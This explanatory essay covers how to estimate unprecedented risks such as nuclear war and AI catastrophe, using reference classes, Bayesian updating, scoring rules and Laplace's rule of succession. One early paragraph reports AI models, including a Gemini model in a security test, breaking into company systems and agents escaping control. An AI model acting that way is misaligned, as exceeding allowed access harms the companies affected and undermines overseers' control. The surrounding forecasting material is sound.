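# Estimating Risks That Have No Historical Precedent: Reference Classes, Absurdity and Fiction

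## What makes a risk unprecedented

An unprecedented risk is the possibility of a harmful event that has never happened, or has never happened on the scale in question. Examples include a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states and a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. An analyst can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires and dividing by the number of houses. An unprecedented risk has no past cases to count, but governments can't wait for one before they decide how many warheads to keep on alert, and companies can't wait for one before they decide whether to release a new AI system.

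In 2024, the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked American insurers what they would lose if a car bomb holding 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), a paper on estimating harms from advanced AI, opens with this request. Nobody has ever set off such a bomb in a city, but the insurers could still work out the damage because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. It is much harder to estimate how likely such an attack was.

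### Three kinds of novelty

Most disasters have precedents. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster with a top record in prediction tournaments, points out in an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus that wars, famines and pandemics have recurred often enough for people to estimate their frequency. An event can depart from that pattern in three ways, and each leaves a forecaster with different material to work from.

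A risk may be unprecedented in its scale. Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that included a question about a pandemic killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The Black Death may have killed that large a share in the fourteenth century, though the figures are too poor to be sure, and nothing since has come close. But smaller pandemics are common, so forecasters can look at how quickly pandemics become rarer as they get larger.

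Some events have long been possible but have never happened. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so for 77 years at least two states have been able to fight a nuclear war with each other, and none have. A forecaster can draw on those 77 years, some near misses, and the history of conventional wars, because de Neufville thinks nuclear wars would probably escalate in similar ways.

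Finally, the event may not have been possible until recently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The centuries without such an event are not evidence that it is unlikely, because no such systems existed. There are now some partial precursors. Google disclosed in September 2026 that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents. A spokesman for the European Commission, quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". He meant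 something much smaller than loss of control as the Consensus defines it, which leaves no clear way to get control back. A forecaster has to judge whether such incidents are milder cases of the same kind of event as a catastrophe or a different kind of event.

Some risks are new in more than one way. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be larger than anything on modern record and would also depend on recent technology. The tournament Williams describes offers limited evidence of how this added novelty affects forecasts. Its participants were 89 superforecasters (people with top records on short-term questions) and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability of a natural pandemic of that size by 2100, with medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 0.85% for the specialists. For an engineered one, the superforecasters'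 median was 0.8% and the specialists' was 3%. For human extinction by an engineered pathogen, the medians were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only seven specialists answered the final survey and the organisers had recruited partly among people who already worried about extinction. The pattern is still consistent with people relying more on their own assumptions when they have less historical evidence.

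### What the probability of a single event means

A figure like 0.8% is hard to interpret when the event will happen once or never. On one reading, a probability is a frequency, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a difficulty with this reading, known as the problem of the single case. If probability is just the share of actual outcomes, a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin never tossed has none. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability by infinite sequences of trials, wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 has no meaning either.

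The other reading takes a probability to be a degree of belief. Suppose someone flips a coin and covers it. It has already landed, so "50%" can only describe what the onlooker knows. Philosophers have made this precise with bets: a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 3 cents is the fair price for a one-dollar ticket on nuclear war by 2050 believes in it to degree 3%. The price can be fair in their eyes without anyone placing the bet, which is just as well, because bets on catastrophe are hard to collect. (Before the solar eclipse of August 1999, the Encyclopedia notes, a man in Britain placed one that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.)

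Degrees of belief are personal, but they are still subject to rules. Suppose someone puts the chance that the first nuclear war starts in the 2030s at 3%, the chance that it starts in the 2040s at 3%, and the chance that it starts in either decade at 5%. If they trade tickets that pay $1 at those odds, an opponent can buy the "either decade" ticket from them for 5 cents and sell them the two single-decade tickets for 6 cents in total. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the opponent keeps a cent. Someone whose prices follow the laws of probability can't be forced into a sure loss of this kind.

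That requirement is weak, and a person can meet it while believing absurd things. Frequencies can serve as evidence about what to believe. For example, the philosopher Frank Ramsey held that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the share of yellow toadstools that are. The frequency reading does not apply directly to a one-off event, but a forecaster who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can still use every frequency that bears on it.

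### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

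The first term on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. For example, a prior probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

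Counting cases shows why the jump is smaller than people often expect. Out of 10,000 claims with a 1% prior, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and a twentieth of the false ones, a ratio of 10, then 50 true claims and 495 false ones have the same evidence behind them, and 50 out of 545 is again about 9%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would bring the odds to 100 to 99, slightly better than even. Independence matters a lot here because two newspaper reports of one incident are close to being a single piece of evidence.

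The estimate also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.01%, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 0.1%, and a prior of exactly zero stays at zero regardless of the evidence. Strong evidence is scarce for an unprecedented risk, so much of the final estimate comes from the prior, and it matters where people get theirs.

One way to estimate a risk is from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes are evidence about it. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. In the tournament, teams searched the historical record for pathogens that had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. They most often arrived at a base rate of 0.3 to 0.35% a year, or about one every three centuries, which implies a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. For natural pathogens, the median superforecaster estimated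 3.63% and the median specialist 8.14%, and forecasters most commonly cited modern medicine as the reason for going below the base rate. They disagreed about which centuries to count, and similar disputes recur throughout the subject.

Other priors come from mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics, and which can produce systematic errors, or biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the example of judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. Diseases kill about 16 times as many people as accidents, but people in one experiment judged the two about equally deadly. A follow-up study found that such errors tracked newspaper coverage. This shortcut works badly for events that have no instances to recall. Yudkowsky cites research finding that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst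 flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. A related shortcut, the absurdity heuristic, leads people to rate a claim as improbable because it resembles nothing familiar.

People also take a starting probability, or a starting list of possibilities, from stories instead of observation. This is called a fictional prior. For example, someone who has watched twenty films about rebellious machines, and seen the humans win in eighteen, might come away feeling that humanity's chances are about 90%. But scriptwriters chose all twenty endings, so the number of observed cases is still zero. Someone who treats such endings as data is using fictional evidence.

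### Scoring a forecast

If a probability is a degree of belief, we need a way to tell good beliefs from bad ones. Forecasters mostly use two scores. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The table shows both scores (using natural logarithms) for the 9% from the example above and for the tournament's two medians for extinction by an engineered pathogen.

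| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.83 | 0.0081 | −2.41 | −0.094 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.010 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −0.0001 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event has a 9% chance expects a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.082 for saying 9%, 0.090 for saying zero and 0.094 for saying 20%. But the two scores treat small probabilities very differently. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score, while the logarithmic penalty is twice as large for 0.01%.

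If the event doesn't happen, they differ by at most about a hundredth on either score. Even if 1% were the right figure, it would take around a hundred comparable questions to expect one event, and there aren't that many for unprecedented risks. After an extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. In practice, forecasters build their track records on short-term questions that resolve frequently, and Williams calls it an open question whether that skill carries over to questions about 2100.

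### When no probability seems to fit

Some economists doubt that one-off events should be given probabilities at all. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where the odds can be measured, either by calculation, as with a die, or from records, as when an insurer tabulates fires in buildings. He contrasted these with a manufacturer's decision about whether to enlarge a factory. The extension will either be profitable or not, but the decision is "so entirely unique that there are no others", or too few, to tabulate. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the possible outcomes can be listed but there is no sound basis for giving them probabilities.

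Knight drew the line less sharply than people who cite him sometimes suggest. He granted that nothing is absolutely unique, so one can always form a class by accepting a looser similarity, and that the manufacturer will form an estimate and act on it. He also noticed that one can classify the judge instead of the event, by asking how often this person has been right across all sorts of decisions, which is roughly what forecasting tournaments do.

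People who treat probabilities as betting prices can reply that anyone can name a price for any ticket, but that price may be a range. A careful person might pay no more than 1 cent for the one-dollar ticket on nuclear war and refuse to sell it for less than 10 cents, with no evidence to favor any particular price in between. On this view, Knightian uncertainty is a wide range of defensible probabilities. This seems the most useful way to interpret it, because a range can still guide a decision. If a precaution is worth its cost at 1%, it is also worth it at 10%, so nobody needs to know which figure is right.

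Estimating a risk is harder still when nobody can list the possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this is the case for advanced AI, unlike medicine, where a regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver but knows what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. They divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can try to estimate the probability of an imagined event, as they might for the Atlanta bomb. For unimagined events, they can at best set aside some probability for "something else". The probabilities then add up to one, but Bayes' rule is of little use, since nobody can say how likely a given piece of evidence would be if "something else" were going to happen. Carpenter and colleagues propose that people keep writing detailed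 scenarios and give them to insurance underwriters to price. That moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, though it gives no direct count of how many are left.

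## Choosing a reference class

A base rate depends on which past cases someone chooses for the reference class. The usual example comes from Israel in the 1970s, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a high school course on judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to estimate how long the rest would take. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports estimates of 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the course.

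Fox already knew about the other teams when he made his first estimate, but it fell in the same range as everyone else's. The team had forecast from its own plan and its progress so far, which Kahneman and his colleagues call taking the inside view. Someone who takes the outside view sets those details aside and starts from the statistics of similar cases.

### From a question to a base rate

The forecaster starts by naming the outcome precisely enough that people will later agree on whether it happened. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock (2012) uses what psychologists call the clairvoyance test, which requires that a genuine clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it means. "Will Greece formally withdraw from the Eurozone by May 2013?" passes the test, but "The Eurozone is doomed" does not. For Kahneman's team, finishing a textbook and getting it into schools were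 separate outcomes, and the team eventually achieved only the first.

The next step is to list candidate classes. For the curriculum, these might be teams writing a new course from scratch, all textbook projects, or everything the same education ministry had paid for. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they trained forecasters to consider several classes before looking at anything specific to the event. The order matters because someone who already has an answer in mind can usually find a class that supports it.

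Then the forecaster counts the cases, including those that are easy to miss. A team that gives up produces no book, so anyone who counted only finished curricula would have found a failure rate of zero. Fox counted from memory, and Kahneman concedes in McKinsey Quarterly that the count fell short of scientific standards, but it was still far closer to the actual outcome than the team's own plan.

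If 8 of 20 teams gave up, the base rate is 40%. When the event could happen at any time, the forecaster divides the number of events by years of exposure instead of by the number of cases, as the teams in the 2022 tournament did for deadly pathogens.

Finally, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to adjust for the case at hand. Suppose a "slightly below average" rating is 1.5 times as common among teams that give up as among teams that finish (an invented figure). The odds of giving up then rise from 40:60 to 60:60, and the probability from 40% to 50%. People adjust too much for most details, because a vivid detail may be nearly as common among the successes as among the failures. Superforecasters start with the base rate even on trivial questions. In an example from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, quoted by Econlib, someone guessing whether a particular family owns a pet first looks up the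 share of American households that do, about 62%, and only then thinks about the family.

### Evidence that the method works

In project planning, there is good evidence that conventional forecasts are inaccurate, but much less evidence that reference class forecasting corrects them. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article for project managers, reports that many projects in a large sample, public and private, still underperform despite better tools and more expertise, and attributes this to the inside view. The American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005, and planners first applied it to a tram line in Edinburgh, as *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes. They later used it for London's Crossrail. The method grew out of a study that measured the inaccuracy of conventional forecasts, not the accuracy of the new ones. Planners can use it without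 knowing why the old forecasts were too low. Some planners are sincerely optimistic and others lower their estimates to win funding, but the final costs of past projects include the effects of both.

Tournaments allow a better test, since organisers can randomly assign people to training and score everyone on the same questions. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Using comparison classes (another name for reference classes) was most strongly associated with accuracy.

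That doesn't show that using reference classes caused the improvement. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions, look for causes and imagine best and worst cases. This group improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the group that learned about base rates. People's reports of how they reasoned are also unreliable.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, got around the second problem by analysing forecasters' written explanations. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong-un does when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise comparison classes like the second forecaster's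 and ran it on about 97,000 explanations from two sets of tournaments. Forecasters who used comparison classes more often were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 in one set and 0.32 in the other. In the year with tick boxes, the classifier's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.33, and the forecasters' own ticks at only 0.15.

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Some of that may reflect effort, because the classifier gave much higher scores to longer explanations, but the use of comparison classes still predicted accuracy better than length did. Using comparison classes seems fairly likely to help. However, the evidence comes from questions that ran from a few weeks to about a year, most of them about politics, where past cases are usually easy to find.

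### One event, many classes

The English logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In an example from *The Logic of Chance*, nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. If John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, his chance of benefiting is 10% by one class and 90% by the other, and both figures may be correct.

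The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when the classes are nested, as when an insurer has figures for drivers, young drivers, and young drivers in one city. It doesn't help Smith, because neither of his two classes contains the other and nobody has kept figures on Englishmen with tuberculosis.

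It is tempting to think that only people who define probability as frequency have this problem, and that anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can ignore it. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues otherwise. The problem, in his view, arises whenever the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, and he finds a version of it in each of the main interpretations:

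- The classical interpretation divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, and the answer depends on how one divides them.
- On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so one has to say which evidence.
- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so one has to say which features belong to the set-up.
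- If degrees of belief have to match known frequencies, one has to say which frequencies.

Some versions escape the problem, such as one that requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with each other, as in the betting argument. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by the resulting numbers. He concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition. Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no single probability independent of such conditions. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but Smith still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to board the ship.

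Doctors also have to choose a reference class whenever they apply trial results to a patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that they treat the probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies that this misidentifies the problem and so doesn't solve it.

Tetlock's question about Greece shows how much an estimate can depend on the reference class. When he posed it in December 2012, the euro was almost 14 years old, and its members had used it for a combined 188 country-years without an exit. Greece also belonged to the class of countries sharing a currency with their neighbors. Several such unions had broken up, including the one between the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which lasted about five weeks in 1993. Greece was also a heavily indebted country that couldn't devalue.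 Argentina had been in a similar position in 2001, with its peso fixed to the dollar, and it gave up the fixed rate in January 2002. All three classes are reasonable, and they suggest anything from almost no risk to a serious one. Greece kept the euro. Mellers and colleagues mention a Greek exit as an example of a unique event, for which no reference class exists, but it seems more accurate to say that it had too many.

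Different experts also notice different classes. In *Multitudinous outside views*, the superforecaster David Manheim illustrates this with the question of how long Kim Jong-un will live. A demographer would look at North Korean men of his age, whose life expectancy is 68. A family historian would note that his father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. A political scientist would look at dictators of small countries, then perhaps only at those who have nuclear weapons and remember that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons program, a class whose only member is Kim. Manheim concludes that a reference class always depends on a model of what matters, so the outside view contains some of the inside view.

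### Narrow classes, broad classes and how to combine them

A narrower reference class contains cases more like the one being forecast, but fewer of them. *Combining forecasts*, a tutorial, uses the example of whether the book *Will* would stay in the top three of a bestseller list. The class with the most data, books in the top three the week before, was the least similar to *Will*. Books that had jumped from eighth place to first were a closer match, but there were only two, and one of them had stayed in the top three.

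The Greek case involves the same trade-off, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose there were 200 past debt crises in countries that couldn't print the currency they used, and in 10 of them the country abandoned that currency within a year. That is a rate of 5%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. Suppose there were also four crises in which creditors openly threatened to cut off the country's banks, as they might do to Greece, and in one of them the country abandoned its currency. That is a rate of 25%, but with only four cases the interval runs from under 1% to about 81%.

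A hierarchical model uses both. It treats the true rate in the narrow class as one draw from a spread of rates across similar classes, centred on the broad rate. If the narrow class has $n$ cases, of which $x$ had the outcome, and the broad rate is $m$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{x + k\,m}{n + k}$$

This is what the forecaster would get by adding $k$ imaginary cases to the narrow class, with the outcome occurring in them at exactly the broad rate. The number $k$ depends on how much similar classes differ from one another. If exit rates were nearly the same across regions and decades, membership of a narrower class would tell us little, and $k$ should be large. If they varied widely, $k$ should be small. With $k = 16$, the Greek estimate is (1 + 0.8)/20, or 9%. The table shows how the estimate changes with $k$ and with the number of narrow cases. (It assumes that class rates follow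 a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions.)

| $k$ | Typical spread of class rates around 5% | Estimate with 1 exit in 4 cases | Estimate with 10 exits in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±10 points | 15% | 23% |
| 16 | ±5 points | 9% | 19% |
| 36 | ±4 points | 7% | 16% |

Forty narrow cases largely outweigh the broad class, while four raise the estimate only slightly. For most unprecedented risks there is too little data to estimate $k$, so people calculate the same weighted average but choose the weights by judgment. *Combining forecasts* suggests scoring each class out of ten for how much data it has and how closely it resembles the case. Scores of 8 for the broad class and 2 for the narrow one give 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, which is again 9%.

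The method of averaging matters a lot when the rates are small and far apart. If one class gives 0.1% and another gives 10%, and they have equal weights, the ordinary average is about 5%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 1%. The Good Judgment Project used the second method, with a correction, to combine its forecasters' predictions, and it did very well for pooling many people's opinions on the same question. For reference classes, though, the ordinary average is usually better. If there is an even chance that 10% is the correct rate, the risk is at least 5%, however low the other rate is.

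Forecasters can't use an averaging rule to decide which classes to include. Two classes with mostly the same cases shouldn't each get full weight. A commenter on Manheim's essay pointed out that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary, so it is hard to see what sensible starting weights would be. Manheim replied that weights aren't really the answer and that a good causal model makes the choice easier. In the tournaments, some of his colleagues forecast asset prices by building their own models from historical data, and he easily beat them by using the probabilities implied by the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell later at a fixed price).

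*Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reference classes are most useful when their members share the causes at work in the new case. A detailed model is more likely to be accurate when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases. When neither condition holds, as is normal for an unprecedented risk, the paper recommends combining several reference classes and then adjusting for the specifics of the case.

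### Reference class tennis

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about how far to trust reference classes. Hanson treated the arrival of advanced AI as the next in a short series of jumps in economic growth, after farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought this series couldn't support a forecast. He argued that the outside view works when the causes hardly change from one case to the next, as when students estimate when they will finish an essay. When something new changes the causes, people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. For such cases he recommended a "weak inside view", which means finding the largest change in the underlying causes and describing what would follow in rough, qualitative terms.

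Hanson objected that anyone can invent a plausible causal story. He argued that we learn which concepts are useful by applying them to familiar cases, where mistakes show up, so we should rely on the concepts that worked there when we reason about unfamiliar cases. Skeptics also asked whether there was any evidence that the weak inside view beats chance. Neither side had a record of how each style of reasoning had performed on past questions, which would have been the natural way to settle the dispute.

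Yudkowsky later used the phrase "reference class tennis" for a recurring type of argument in which one person proposes a favorite reference class and the other responds with a different one. He said these arguments have three features: many classes are available and everyone prefers their own; the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another; and people cite the class to end the discussion, as if looking at details were a sign of bad reasoning. His ancient example is Socrates, who argued in Plato's *Phaedo* that opposites come from opposites (the larger from the smaller, waking from sleeping), so the living must come from the dead, and souls must survive somewhere between death and rebirth.

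One problem with this definition is that it assumes the error it is meant to identify. People who think their class fits the case will deny that the second mark applies to them, so accusing them of the error only restates the disagreement. The second mark is still a useful test, because people can apply it by making a comparison. Argentina and euro members such as Slovakia differ from one another in so many ways that Greece doesn't stand out among them. It is much harder to say the same of a technology that could take over designing its own successors.

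Another reply is that tournament forecasters face the same choice and still do well. Every question about a coup or a treaty fits dozens of classes, and no rule determines which to use. If the choice were arbitrary, forecasting skill should be hard to find, but Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, over hundreds of questions, which is too long for luck to explain. Before Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, the polls were fairly close and bookmakers' odds were approaching even. The superforecasters mostly gave independence about a 15% chance, and it lost. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, thinks they benefited from knowing how voters had behaved before similar votes, including those in which Quebec stayed in Canada.

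This is good evidence that choosing a class isn't always arbitrary, but it is less reassuring about unprecedented risks, where nobody can learn which classes to trust by seeing hundreds of questions resolve. Tournament questions may also be easier. In one year, about 70% of them ended with the status quo intact, so a forecaster could do fairly well by always predicting no change. Tetlock's earlier research found that political analysts could hardly beat chance on events more than about a year away.

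### What people now mean by "outside view"

Hanson and Yudkowsky used "outside view" for the same practice, but Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argues that the term has since spread to so many others that people should stop using it. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. His list for "inside view" is just as mixed, and one well-known forecast of when transformative AI will arrive appears on both lists. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

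Kokotajlo objects to calling other practices "the outside view" because the shared name gives them a reputation that comes from the good record of reference class forecasting. He doesn't object to the practices themselves. For example, someone who suspects that their friends are too excited about AI might push their own estimate of its arrival back by ten years "on the outside view". That person has chosen the ten years by intuition and ignored any biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo wants people to name the specific method instead. He reserves "reference class" for a reasonably large set of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, Hanson's argument from farming and industry is an analogy, so the tournament results give it little support, though that doesn't make it worthless.

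Two later reviews of the post defended the term. One reviewer found the distinction very useful and noted that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes dropping those words. He would rather ask people what they mean by "outside view". The other reviewer saw a real pattern in the two lists, since the practices people call outside views involve looking for regularities and the ones they call inside views involve looking for mechanisms. One can go further and treat most of the first list as implicit reference class reasoning. Deferring to experts, for instance, relies on how often experts have been right.

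Kokotajlo called the milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. The disagreement is partly about how often the confusion happens in practice, which nobody has measured. The confusion probably matters little for ordinary questions. It matters more for rare catastrophes, where two people can both say that the outside view gives a risk of 1%. One may have counted several hundred cases, while the other finds the idea far-fetched and has picked a small number. Asking each of them for their list of cases is a quick way to tell which they did.

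## Estimating a rate when nothing has happened yet

In 2013, a Canadian broadcaster covered a dispute about the joints in a gas pipeline. One side called their safety "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. The other side answered that the risk might be very small but couldn't be zero. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) examine how small such a risk is. A base rate doesn't help, because zero failures divided by any number of years is zero, so two years without a failure give the same estimate as two hundred.

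The same problem arises with nuclear war. In the 76 full years since the first Soviet bomb test, from 1950 to 2025, no two nuclear powers fired nuclear weapons at each other. To get an annual probability from that record, a forecaster has to add something to it, and methods differ in what they add.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose the annual chance of a nuclear exchange is some constant $p$ that nobody knows. Laplace's prior treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the chance is $p$, the probability of $n$ quiet years in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so Bayes' rule gives each value of $p$ a weight proportional to that number. The probability of an exchange in the next year is the weighted average of $p$:

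$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

With 76 quiet years this is 1/78, or about 1.3%.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* reaches the same answer without calculus, using billiard balls. One ball rolls onto a table, and its distance from the left edge stands for the unknown annual chance of war. Another ball then rolls for each year, and it counts as a war if it stops to the left of the first. All 76 balls so far have stopped to the right. The next ball will stop to the left of the first only if it is the leftmost of all 78. Each ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance is 1 in 78.

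Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace, who has been ridiculed for this example ever since, immediately added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. The rule is for someone who knows the record and nothing else. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows what happens when the rule is used to estimate someone's chance of living another year, ignoring what we know about aging. A ten-year-old gets an 11/12 chance and an eighty-year-old gets an 81/82 chance.

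### The Jeffreys prior and the rule of three

Laplace's prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a year of each. It puts more weight on values of $p$ close to 0 or 1, on the idea that many events are either nearly impossible or nearly certain. With this prior, the estimate is 0.5/77, or roughly 0.65% a year, about half of Laplace's figure.

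Another approach uses no prior and finds the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. If the annual chance were $p$, the probability of 76 quiet years would be $(1-p)^{76}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a $p$ of about 3.9%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer for $n$ quiet years is roughly $3/n$, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three.

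The 3.9% is an upper bound, and people get into trouble when they use it as a best estimate, because a figure that is cautious in one calculation can understate the risk in the next. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, describes a case from Smith's family. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With no false positives before hers, the rule of three gives a false-positive rate of at most 3 in 13,000. Using that upper bound puts Casey's chance of having the disorder at about 2%, because the higher the false-positive rate, the less alarming a positive result is. Using the average rate from a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test puts it at about 5%.

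### What moves the estimate

Counting months instead of years barely changes the estimate. The 76 years contain 912 months, and Laplace's rule applied to months gives a 1.30% chance of a nuclear exchange in the next twelve, compared with 1.28% for years. The length of a trial matters more when the record is short. In an example from Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), a seismologist and her assistant have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. The seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend dropping trials altogether. If nothing has happened in a period of length $T$, their formula for the chance that nothing happens in a further period $t$ is $T/(T+t)$. This gives a 1/2 chance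 of an earthquake in the next decade and a 1/77 chance (1.3%) of a nuclear exchange in the next year.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Someone might argue that the Cold War is a poor guide to the present and count only the 34 full years from 1992 to 2025. Laplace's rule then gives 1/36, or 2.8%, more than double the earlier figure. The estimate rises because the forecaster has dropped more than half of the years without a war, which gives more weight to the imaginary year with a war in it, and not because the years since 1992 were more dangerous.

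The estimate also depends on whether the trials are years or crises. Suppose historians agreed on ten crises since 1950 in which a nuclear exchange was a real possibility (an invented number). None led to an exchange, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance that the next crisis will. If crises keep coming at the old pace, the risk is about 1.1% a year, which is close to the earlier answer. But if the next decade has five crises, the risk for the decade is 5/16, or 31%, while counting years gives 11% however tense the decade is. Counting crises seems better in principle, since the estimate then responds to the state of the world. However, with only ten trials instead of 76, the prior has more influence, and people will disagree about what counts as a crisis.

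### Is 39% over fifty years believable?

Laplace's rule can also forecast longer periods. Each further quiet year would lower the estimate for the year after it, and multiplying the yearly chances together gives a simple formula for the probability of $t$ more quiet years:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+t+1}$$

For the next 50 years this is 77/127, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of a nuclear exchange.

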